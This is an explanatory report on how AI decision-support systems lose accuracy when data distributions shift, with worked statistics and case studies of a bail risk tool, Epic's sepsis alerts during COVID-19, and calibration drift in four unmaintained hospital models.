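# Verifying the competence of AI decision-support systems when the data change

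## Competence, past performance and changing data

A decision-support system is software that gives a person a prediction, ranking or recommendation but leaves the decision to them. Hospitals use these systems to identify patients who may be developing sepsis, courts use them to estimate whether an arrested person will return for trial, and armed forces use them to propose targets. Many of these systems learn from records of past cases, and the people who buy or approve them judge them largely by how well they did on other past cases. Past performance is a good guide as long as new cases resemble old ones. When the cases change, it becomes less reliable, and nobody can immediately tell how much less, because evidence from the new conditions takes time to arrive.

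Bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, are a clear example of decision support. A judge must decide whether to release an arrested person on a signature or require cash bail. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and criminal history to score three risks: a missed court date, a new crime and a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation, which the judge is free to ignore. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues tested the tool in a randomized trial, reported in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) and discussed below.

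### The basic terms

A system's competence is how well it does its task on the cases it will meet, which is different from its score on past cases. A bail tool may have sorted arrestees from ten years ago very well, but its competence now depends on whom the police arrest this year.

A data distribution is how often each kind of case, together with its outcome, occurs in a setting. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres in seven countries. At the specialist cancer centres, 26% of patients had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at the other centres. Moving a model from one type of centre to the other changes the data distribution, even though the disease and the software stay the same. A distribution shift is any difference between the data distribution in testing and in use.

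An outcome label is the true answer for a case, used to check the system's output. For a tumour model, the label is whether the tumour turned out to be malignant; for the bail tool, it is whether the person came back to court. The time between output and label, called the label lag, can be minutes or years, and some labels never arrive. If the judge demands cash bail, nobody finds out what the person would have done after release on a signature. Ben-Michael and colleagues discuss this as the "selective labels problem". A similar problem occurs in hospitals, where doctors who act on a warning may prevent the event the system predicted, making the warning look like a false alarm.

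A score may measure discrimination, which is how well a system ranks cases by risk, or calibration, which is how closely its stated probabilities match the frequencies later observed. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates both with ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. On 894 women, it had an AUROC, the usual measure of discrimination, of 0.91. This means that if we pick at random one woman with a malignant tumour and one with a benign tumour, the model gives the higher probability to the woman with the malignant tumour 91% of the time. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5. If the model is also well calibrated, about one in ten women with a stated probability of 10% will have a malignant tumour.

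If every predicted probability were divided by 100, the ranking would not change, so the AUROC would still be 0.91. But no woman's predicted probability could exceed 1%, so a surgeon who follows the commonly recommended threshold of 10% would offer advanced surgery to nobody.

The passage of time can have a similar, if less drastic, effect. EuroSCORE is a model that predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. The 2023 paper by Van Calster and colleagues discusses its performance in records of 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011. At the start of the period, 4.1% of patients died and the model's average prediction was 5.6%. By the end, 2.8% died and the average prediction had risen to 7.6%. The AUROC moved between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline, so anyone monitoring only the AUROC would have missed that the predicted risk had risen to more than two and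 a half times the actual death rate.

### From a test score to a decision

Someone who reads that a system scored 95%, and concludes that its advice will lead to good decisions, has made three inferences:

1. From the sample to the past distribution: the system was right on 95% of the test cases, so it would have been right on about 95% of all the cases from which the testers drew them.
2. From the past distribution to the future one: it will be right on about 95% of the cases still to come.
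3. From the system's accuracy to the quality of the human decision: a person who receives its advice will decide better.

The step from sample to past distribution has strong statistical support. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give sufficient conditions for it. The test cases must be independent of the model, which means the developers must not have used them for training. They must also be drawn independently from the same distribution, and there must be enough of them. Under these conditions, the law of large numbers brings the score close to the true average, and standard formulas bound the error.

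Even here, someone has to take the assumption of a single distribution on trust, because it is, as Freiesleben and Zezulka put it, "not directly testable". They cite an attempt to reproduce the distribution behind ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers used to compare image-recognition models. When another team rebuilt the collection by imitating the original procedure, the models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs. The team attributed the drop to subtle differences in how the photographs were collected. If a careful attempt to draw from the same distribution can miss by that much, a hospital that makes no such attempt has little reason to assume that its data come from a single distribution.

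*New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of test questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. Estimating accuracy across that population requires a larger margin of error, because the testers might have drawn different questions. But no sampling formula extends the estimate to dissimilar questions.

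Inferring future performance from past performance therefore requires evidence about the world, and the existing evidence is discouraging. Van Calster and colleagues report a test of one model for predicting deaths among hospital patients with COVID-19, on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. Based on the spread of the results, the number of actual deaths in a new group could plausibly be anywhere from 0.23 to 1.89 times the number the model predicted. The paper's title denies that validated models exist because each validation covers only one place and one period. Rankings have held up better. The models stayed in the same order of accuracy on the rebuilt ImageNet, and EuroSCORE continued to rank patients about as well as before. A past test may thus be a fair guide to which of two systems is better but a poor guide to how often either will be wrong.

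Engineering guidance has the same limit. The University of York's *Verification of the learned model* sensibly calls for evidence on all defined operating scenarios in the defined operating environment, but does not address what happens when the environment departs from that definition. It also lists assumptions about the environment among the things that are hard to specify and verify.

Advice can have some influence on decisions without making them better. In the Dane County trial, chance determined whether the judge saw the tool's recommendation. The judge's decision agreed with the recommendation in 69.9% of cases without it and 75.5% with it, but the rate of wrong decisions did not change. Following the recommendations more often would probably not have helped, because on their own they tended to do worse than the judge, mostly by setting bail for people who would have committed no crime.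 The trial covers one county and interim data, but a laboratory study by Green and Chen, reviewed in *Man and machine* (2026), shows that people can also fail to benefit fully from a tool that is more accurate than they are. Participants who received algorithmic advice predicted more accurately than those without it, but still did significantly worse than the algorithm.

Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore require any use of a score in decisions to meet separate conditions that accuracy does not guarantee. The rule for acting on the score must reflect the costs and benefits of acting, treat subgroups fairly and have no bad effects on the wider system.

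### How a good score goes wrong

Arithmetic shows how much can be lost between past and future. Suppose a system is right on 98% of routine cases and 70% of unusual ones, and that routine cases make up 90% of the test set. Its score is

0.90 × 98% + 0.10 × 70% = 95.2%.

With 10,000 test cases, the 95% margin of sampling error is 1.96 × √(0.952 × 0.048 / 10,000), or about 0.4 percentage points. The testers can state with some confidence that the accuracy lies between 94.8% and 95.6%.

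Then conditions change, and unusual cases become 60% of the total. The accuracy is now

0.40 × 98% + 0.60 × 70% = 81.2%.

The score of 81.2% is 14 points below the original 95.2%, a drop more than thirty times the margin of error. The system now gets 188 cases in every thousand wrong, up from 48. Its accuracy on each kind of case has not changed, and the testers calculated the original score correctly. The margin describes how far the score would have moved if they had drawn another 10,000 cases from the old mix. Testing a million cases would have cut the margin to 0.04 points, but the score on the new mix would still be 81.2%.

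In covariate shift, the mix of cases changes but the relation between a case's features and its outcome does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime pictures and then used at night. A hospital example might be a model trained on data from younger patients and then used for older ones.

In a concept shift, the relation between features and outcome changes. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, give the example of a revised treatment protocol, after which a patient of the same age with the same readings has different prospects. If the mix in the worked example stays at 90 to 10, but accuracy on routine cases falls from 98% to about 82.4% because such cases no longer turn out as they used to, the overall accuracy is again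 81.2%. This time, however, counting the incoming cases would not reveal the change.

Changes in how people record data can fall under either type. The record of an input can change while the patient does not. Butler and colleagues mention models that learned from body-mass figures measured in a clinic and then received figures that patients reported themselves. The definition of an outcome can also change. When doctors moved from the Sepsis-2 definition of sepsis to its successor, Sepsis-3, a different set of patients counted as septic. COVID-19, then a new disease, had no diagnosis code of its own until April 2020, and hospitals entered earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress.

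Such seemingly clerical changes can have sizeable effects. American hospitals switched from one edition of the international diagnosis codes (ICD-9) to the next (ICD-10) in October 2015. *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records* follows models for heart failure and stroke that were trained only on patients up to the end of 2013. Their AUROC fell gradually at first, then rapidly between October and December 2015. Van Calster and colleagues point out that even an improvement in measurement can harm a model's performance, because the model was fitted to the cruder figures. They also describe a hip-fracture model with an AUROC of 0.78 on its test set. When researchers compared only patients who were alike in personal characteristics and in hospital details such as the make of scanner, the AUROC dropped to 0.52, barely better than chance. A new scanner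 or a new way of ordering scans could therefore remove much of that model's apparent skill.

### What the inputs can reveal

Covariate shift changes the inputs, so anyone who keeps them can detect it by comparing this month's cases with those in the test. If the accuracy on each kind of case is known and hasn't changed, the arithmetic above gives the new overall accuracy. Methods for estimating accuracy without outcome labels build on this idea.

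A pure concept shift leaves no such trace, because the same inputs keep arriving with the same frequencies, so anything computed from them looks the same as before, including the system's outputs and its stated uncertainty. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026), a paper on systems that rank shares, contains a theorem that under a strict concept shift, no way of pooling a fixed set of case-by-case error predictions detects the change better than chance. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) notes, however, that an observer with well-chosen time windows may be able to follow the change if it passes through intermediate stages that do alter the inputs.

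Butler and colleagues say that mixed shifts are more common than not in healthcare, and *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) counts mixed shifts among those that a monitor can detect from inputs alone. A hospital that monitors its inputs will therefore often learn that something has changed, and one could argue that pure concept shifts are mainly a theoretical concern. But monitoring inputs will not show the hospital how much the relation between features and outcomes has changed, which determines whether the old accuracy is still informative.

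Monitoring a model's inputs can reveal some changes in how data are recorded but may miss others. Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation, used a model to choose chronically ill patients for follow-up by nurses. In March 2023 a laboratory test kit changed, and the recorded values of one blood enzyme began to drift. According to *A global log for medical AI* (2025), Clalit's monitoring detected the drift in mid-2023. The enzyme carried little weight in the model, so the alarm was correct but did not indicate much damage. A change in how the outcome is defined may not affect the inputs at all. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* suggests that outcome labels taken from discharge codes are more exposed to such changes than labels based on laboratory values.

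An alarm also does not identify the cause of a change. Butler and colleagues imagine a sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. The investigators see that the inputs differ, treat this as a covariate shift and reweight the data to match the new mix of patients, with little success. The inputs differ because the two hospitals use different monitors, which give different readings for the same patient. The investigators needed to recalibrate the measurements, but they could not have learned this from any comparison of input statistics.

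### A record with no failures

The discussion so far has assumed that the system has an error rate to measure. People are often most persuaded by a record with no errors, but how much does such a record prove?

Under the statistical "rule of three", if a failure has not occurred in *n* cases, one can be 95% confident that its rate is at most about 3/*n*. For 300 cases without a failure, the bound is 1%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) credits the rule to the statistician Hanley and derives it. If each case fails with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives very nearly 3/*n* once *n* is above about 30. Eypasch applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had suffered a major blood vessel injury that led to death or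 the loss of a limb. Depending on the series, the absence of such injuries was compatible with a true rate of up to 4 in 1,000 or up to 12 in 100.

The derivation multiplies the same (1 − *p*) by itself *n* times, so it requires independent events with a constant probability, which O'Reilly's *Case Summary* of a business-statistics textbook lists as the condition for the rule. Under a distribution shift, the probability is no longer constant. If the 300 cases included nine routine cases for every unusual one, only 30 were unusual, and for those alone the rule gives a bound of about 10%. If future cases are mainly unusual, the record supports a bound roughly ten times weaker than the one its owner is likely to claim.

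*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) argues that a system's old record can still count as evidence after conditions change, and calculates how much. Its example is a self-driving car that has completed its winter scenarios without failure and now faces summer in the same city. An assessor wants to claim that the car fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000. The assessor starts out 80% confident that the failure rate in each season is no more than one in 10,000, and 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter. On these assumptions, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios support the claim as strongly as about 120 failure-free summer ones. More winter driving adds less and less, because the assessor's prior beliefs limit how much confidence it can provide.

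An exchange rate of eight to one is better than nothing, but it applies to a move from harder conditions to easier ones and depends on the belief that the new conditions are no worse. That belief usually becomes hard to justify early in an epidemic or a war.

### Why the advised person is a weak check

Having a doctor or judge make the decision may not be a sufficient safeguard, because they may not notice when the system starts to fail.

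Users can sometimes tell that the data have changed when the system cannot. A doctor knows that an epidemic has begun, or that the ward has new monitors, and the software may have no input for either fact. But people mainly want advice on questions they could not easily answer themselves, and on those questions they cannot easily recognise a wrong answer. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 420 papers on people who work with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone, and the gain was large where the AI alone was stronger than the person, but not where the person was stronger. In the experiments that also tested the AI by itself, people with AI did worse on average than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. The link between the size of the gain and the AI's relative strength is a correlation, as Vaccaro and colleagues stress. Still, it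 suggests that advice helps most where the AI is stronger than the person, and there the person has little means of spotting its mistakes.

Other obstacles are unrelated to expertise. Israelsen and Ahmed (2018), in *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, observe that automation often removes users from the task, which makes it hard for them to see whether the system is performing as they want. It is also rarely obvious whether new data fit the designers' assumptions. The statistician David Hand says that most people do not know the limitations of these systems. Users who wait for outcome labels will get them late, or only for the cases in which the decision allowed the outcome to be observed.

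The user therefore has to depend on assurance, meaning evidence and argument from someone else that the system is fit for a stated use. Israelsen and Ahmed remark that users often cannot relate to formal evidence of this kind or use it to adjust their trust as they work. Reliance, meaning how far a person follows the advice, matters more in the end than how much that person claims to trust it. Experiments on how people judge an AI's accuracy can measure the gap between reliance and stated trust.

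Hospitals, weather services and armed forces all face this difficulty, and they are worth comparing because they differ in how soon they can check whether a system was right. A forecaster can check Thursday's forecast on Thursday. A hospital may wait weeks for a reliable diagnosis, and the facts about a military target may emerge long after the strike or not at all. Laboratory experiments are also a useful comparison because researchers can change the data on purpose and see who notices. Regulators have to decide what evidence to require before they know how the data will change.

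## Sepsis alerts in American hospitals when COVID-19 arrived

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which a patient's organs begin to fail. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, but doctors often cannot be sure early on that a patient has sepsis, because fever, a fast pulse and confusion have many other causes. Many hospitals therefore use software that warns doctors when a patient may have it. One of the most common is the Epic Sepsis Model, from Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records. In the spring of 2020 the model's alerts multiplied, and the University of Michigan's hospital turned them off without any published measurement of whether they had become less accurate.

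### From patient record to alert

Epic released the first version of the model, a logistic regression, in 2018. It gives fixed weights to items in a patient's record, including any antibiotics, adds up the weighted values and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) explain in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* that Epic developed the model on pooled data from three health organisations, none of which was Michigan.

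The software recalculates the score every 15 to 20 minutes. When the score reaches a threshold that the hospital has chosen, an alert prompts staff to consider treating the patient for sepsis. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8, and Michigan chose 6. Karandeep Singh, who heads Michigan's committee on clinical AI, says in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that the score is the percentage chance that the patient will develop sepsis in the next six hours. If so, a patient who scores exactly 6 has a 94% chance of not developing sepsis in that time, so a hospital with this threshold has accepted many false alarms in advance.

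### The model's record before the pandemic

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 Michigan patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalisations (7%). The model's AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents. At the alert threshold used at Michigan, the model produced alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). Only 12% of the hospitalisations with an alert involved sepsis.

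An alert is most useful when doctors have not already acted. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 hospitalisations with an alert.

Epic disputed the findings. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company called the configuration hypothetical and said that hospitals must tune the model before using it. It argued that a threshold of 6 would suit a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, while ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. Epic also said that staff might have missed the 183 patients without the model. The company told Fierce Healthcare, in *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, that customers can see the full formula and its inputs.

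The argument about thresholds is a partial response to the complaint about too many alerts. But Michigan used a threshold of 6, which is within Epic's recommended range and missed 67% of the cases, and a higher threshold would have missed more. The choice of threshold also can't explain the low AUROC, which doesn't depend on it. The 183 patients are a better argument, although whether they justify the other alerts depends on how much time staff can spare.

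### What counts as sepsis, and when

Most of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures may come from a disagreement about what the model should predict. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. Wong and colleagues used criteria closer to those of federal health agencies. Singh did not accuse Epic of miscalculating.

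The timing of a score matters because the score can reflect what a doctor already suspects. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics. The score rises because antibiotics are one of its inputs, and at two o'clock the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. An evaluation that accepts any score from before two o'clock will count this as a successful prediction, even though the doctor suspected sepsis before the score rose.

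Kamran and colleagues measured how the timing of the scores affected the AUROC in 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations from 2018 to 2020. The AUROC was 0.87 when they used every score up to discharge, and 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, no better than chance, when they used only scores from before the first sign that a doctor suspected sepsis, such as an order for a blood culture or antibiotics. Such orders came before the formal criteria in 85% of sepsis cases, so the last figure covers the period when a warning would usually be needed.

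Part of the drop occurs simply because records contain less information early in a stay. To check this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that did not use doctors' orders as inputs. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, but by less than the Epic model's.

A sepsis model's measured accuracy depends on the definition of sepsis, even when its scores stay the same. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version of Epic's model on 198,494 patient encounters at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in the north-eastern United States, and compared its scores with three standard definitions. Sepsis-3, which researchers commonly use, gave 5,832 cases and an AUROC of 0.89. A definition for public health surveillance gave 3,881 cases and an AUROC of 0.85, and one based on Medicare's rules for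 hospital quality gave 2,366 cases and an AUROC of 0.94. A buyer who sees only one of these AUROCs cannot tell how much of it is due to the definition.

### The surge in alerts

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, collected scores from four health systems between November 2019 and April 2020. They lined up the hospitals by the week of the first COVID-19 case, applied a threshold of 6 everywhere and counted at most one alert per patient per day. The daily figures for all 24 hospitals together were:

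| Time from first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 4 weeks after | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Three weeks after the first case, the hospitals had 35% fewer patients and 43% more alerts than three weeks before it. Nurses at Michigan reported more alerts than they felt able to handle. The hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient.

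The nurses complained about the number of alerts, which people on a ward notice at once. Their complaint did not show that a larger share of the alerts was wrong. The validation could not have shown that either, because it used pre-pandemic patients, and it was not published until June 2021, 14 months after the pause.

### Sicker patients or more false alarms

Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so many of the healthier patients were gone. This raises the proportion of patients with alerts even if nothing else changes, but only to 14% at most. If the total fell by 3,525 patients and none of them would have triggered an alert, the original 953 daily alerts would be spread over the remaining 6,634 patients. The observed proportion was 21%, and cancelled operations cannot explain the additional 410 alerts a day.

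The timing supports the same conclusion. Most of the fall in patient numbers occurred within two weeks of the first case, by which time the proportion of patients with alerts had reached 15%. Over the next three weeks, patient numbers fell by only another 5%, while daily alerts rose by 44%.

The extra alerts must therefore have come from the patients who remained or arrived. One of two main explanations is that these patients were sicker. Wong and colleagues cite earlier work in which more than a quarter of people in hospital with COVID-19 in the first wave went to intensive care or died. A model that warns of deterioration should produce more alerts for such people. This would be a covariate shift towards high-risk patients.

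The second explanation is that COVID-19 gave patients without sepsis a fever and other signs that the model associated with sepsis. That would be a concept shift. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues favour this explanation in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They write that Michigan deactivated the model because of "spurious alerting", and that the pandemic had altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Singh took part in that decision and co-wrote the letter, which gives it authority, but it contains no accuracy figures. The 24-hospital study, which Singh also co-wrote and which appeared four months later, is more cautious and lists the failure to evaluate accuracy as a limitation.

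A rough calculation shows that the share of correct alerts could have fallen or risen sharply with the same increase in alerts. Suppose that 12% of the 953 daily alerts before the pandemic were correct, which makes 114 correct alerts and 839 false ones. The 12% is only a stand-in, because it comes from Michigan and counts hospitalisations, not alerts. The 410 extra alerts brought the daily total to 1,363. The share of correct alerts would have fallen to 8% if all the extra alerts were false, and risen to 38% if they were all correct.

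If the share had instead stayed at exactly 12%, the model's precision would not have changed, but staff would have had to deal with about 1,200 false alarms a day, 360 more than before, in the middle of an epidemic. Even correct alerts might have been of limited use because, as Wong and colleagues point out, many hospital routines for sepsis assume a bacterial infection.

The pause could therefore be reasonable even without proof that the model had deteriorated. The pre-pandemic figures give a rough idea of what patients could have lost. Over ten and a half months, the model flagged 183 patients whose antibiotics were late, or about 17 a month, alongside alerts in more than 600 other hospitalisations a month. If the alerts would have led to earlier treatment for all 17, turning them off was a real loss. Kamran and colleagues' result suggests that the benefit was smaller, because much of the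 model's apparent predictive ability depended on doctors having already reacted. Nobody has published the corresponding numbers for April 2020.

Kamran and colleagues cite a 2023 study of nine hospitals, by Lyons and colleagues, in which the model's discrimination was similar for patients with and without COVID-19 despite a large difference in alerts. This suggests that the model could still rank patients by risk, but it is weak evidence about false alarms at a fixed threshold. If COVID-19 had added five points to every infected patient's score, the AUROC among those patients would not have changed, but many more of them would have crossed the threshold of 6.

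The two explanations also overlap. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis and more patients with several illnesses. Dutta and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the second version, whose AUROC for predicting sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care. They attribute this to the narrower range of risk among very ill patients, which makes them harder to tell apart. The model may therefore rank patients less accurately when a hospital fills with sicker people, even if the disease itself behaves as before.

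### The model since 2020

Michigan later resumed the alerts it had paused. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that all four health systems in their study, including Michigan, were using the first version for live alerts before they moved to the second.

Epic released that second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees instead of using a single weighted sum, and it was trained using the Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis instead of billing codes. Each hospital can also adjust it to local records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters between August 2023 and March 2025. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 at Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland, roughly in line with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. The first version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients, and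 the new one did better at every site.

This is a substantial improvement, but false alarms are still a problem. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The score needed to reach that 60% was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few. The 60% also excludes patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against using scores from that period. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, so the model caught only about 42% of the total in time.

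Under Sepsis-3, a case counts as sepsis only if someone orders cultures and antibiotics. An alert in live use may prompt a doctor to order them, which helps create the label that makes the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the switch, which makes a large effect less likely.

Dutta and colleagues avoided the difficulty by running the model silently, so no clinician saw its scores. Their overall result was as good. Accuracy on the Sepsis-3 definition also held up when they used only scores from before the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotics, a clear improvement on the first version. It dropped to 0.75 when they cut off the scores at the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors often request when they suspect sepsis.

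Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, reported less favourable results from three hospitals near Boston. They studied 31,951 hospitalisations using the second version without local adjustment. They first judged each patient by a single highest score, as most studies do, and found an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. They then checked, hour by hour through each stay, whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. The AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. The hourly method is closer to what a nurse experiences, although its results depend on the choice of time window.

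Tuttle and colleagues also simulated muting the system for eight hours after each alert, a common remedy for too many alerts. The AUROC fell further, to 0.53. They suggest that an early false alarm can suppress a later, correct one. Wong and colleagues recommend muting to reduce the burden on staff, but hospitals have to weigh that benefit against missed warnings.

In August 2025, by Epic's count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* describes a pooled analysis by researchers at Northwell Health that put the Epic Sepsis Model's average AUROC at 0.65. Epic replied that most of the underlying studies concerned its first-generation models. That is a fair defence of the current version, but the result is still relevant to hospitals that use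 the original.

Dutta and colleagues detected no decline in the second version's performance over nearly six months of 2024. None of the three studies of this version covered a shock like the spring of 2020, so how it would perform in a new epidemic is unknown. Local retraining would help only once a hospital had enough records of the new patients and knew which of them had developed sepsis.

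## Four hospital systems followed for up to two years after deployment

Most studies of Epic's sepsis model measured its accuracy over a single period, so they cannot show how accuracy declines over time. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four clinical systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after staff began to use them. Kopanitsa works at the Almazov research centre in Saint Petersburg, whose ethics committee approved the study. Nobody retrained the models, redefined their inputs or moved their alert thresholds during that time, so any decline came from changes in the conditions in which they were used.

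| System | What it predicts | How staff receive it | Predictions | Label lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Transfer to intensive care within 24 hours | Risk score and a list of patients to review | 1,240,000 | 24–72 hours |
| B | Sepsis within 6–12 hours | Real-time alert | 410,000 | 3–14 days |
| C | A diagnosis in specialist outpatient clinics | Shown during the diagnostic review, without an alert | 96,000 | 2–8 weeks |
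| D | A bad outcome within 30 days, from CT or MR images | Risk estimate in the radiology software | 68,000 | 7–30 days |

Kopanitsa excluded systems that the organisation had retrained or adjusted during the study, so the results describe unmaintained systems. A hospital that recalibrated its models every few months might see much less decline.

### Good ranking with wrong probabilities

Every system had met its acceptance criteria before deployment. Each cell below gives the figures from that validation, the first six months of use, and the rest of the study, in that order.

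| System | AUROC | Calibration slope | Calibration intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 0.02, −0.18, −0.36 |
| B | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 0.01, −0.21, −0.41 |
| C | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | −0.01, −0.09, −0.17 |
| D | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 0.00, −0.08, −0.19 |

The slope and intercept describe how stated risks relate to what happened. Both use log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of an event divided by the probability of no event. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* gives the usual formula, which a statistician fits to the stated risks and the observed outcomes:

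log-odds of the actual risk = intercept + slope × log-odds of the stated risk.

A perfectly calibrated model has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. A slope below 1 means the predicted risks are too spread out.

System A's last figures show what this means for patients. A stated risk of 50% has log-odds of 0, so the formula gives −0.36 + 0.71 × 0 = −0.36, which is an actual risk of 41%. The same calculation for other stated risks gives:

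| Stated risk | Actual risk |
|---|---|
| 2% | 4% |
| 7% | 10% |
| 22% | 22% |
| 50% | 41% |
| 90% | 77% |

The stated risk still rises with the actual risk in every row, so these errors alone would not change the AUROC. But if the ward reviews only patients whose stated risk is at least 10%, it will miss a patient whose actual risk is 10%, because that patient's stated risk is now 7%. The highest stated risks are too high, so a doctor who takes a stated 90% literally will overestimate the chance that the patient is about to deteriorate.

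The table assumes the slope and intercept come from one fitted line. Statisticians sometimes estimate the intercept separately, with the slope fixed at 1, in which case −0.36 would mean the stated risks were too high on average. Kopanitsa does not specify which method the study used, so the table shows how large the errors implied by such figures are, but may not match System A's actual errors.

A slope of 0.71 is a serious loss, though lower slopes have been reported. *Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission* reports slopes between 0.37 and 0.85 for four COVID-19 models tested on patients in low- and middle-income countries. System A's slope fell within that range even though the system was still being used in its own organisation. The slope can also mislead when read alone, as Stevens and Poppe warned in a 2018 abstract in *Methods for Evaluation of medical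 prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB)*. If every patient's actual odds were half the stated odds, every prediction would be wrong, but the slope would still be 1 and only the intercept would show the error.

Kopanitsa concludes that calibration deteriorates before discrimination. Systems A and B support this well. In their first six months, both calibration slopes fell by 0.13, well outside the margin of error, while both AUROCs fell by only 0.01, which could be chance. As with EuroSCORE, monitoring only the AUROC would have missed the problem, here for six months. System D fits the pattern less well. Its AUROC fell by 0.03 in the first six months, when its slope was still statistically compatible with 1, and it went on to lose more discrimination than any other system.

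Ötles and Oh (2021) found a similar pattern in earlier work at another hospital. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, they tested a model for hospital-acquired infections on 26,864 hospital stays between July 2020 and June 2021, and compared the results with those of the year before. The AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.778 to 0.767, but the Brier score worsened from 0.163 to 0.189. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0).

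### Missing and late inputs

Kopanitsa also recorded, for every prediction, which inputs were missing and how late the others arrived. In Systems A and B, missing data increased most among recent vital signs, laboratory results still pending when the model ran, and forms staff had not yet filled in.

Such gaps could plausibly produce the low slopes. The developers fitted the model to records in which a pulse or blood result had a certain predictive value. If the latest reading is six hours old, it is weaker evidence of the patient's current state, but the model gives it the same weight, so the predicted risks are more extreme than the evidence justifies.

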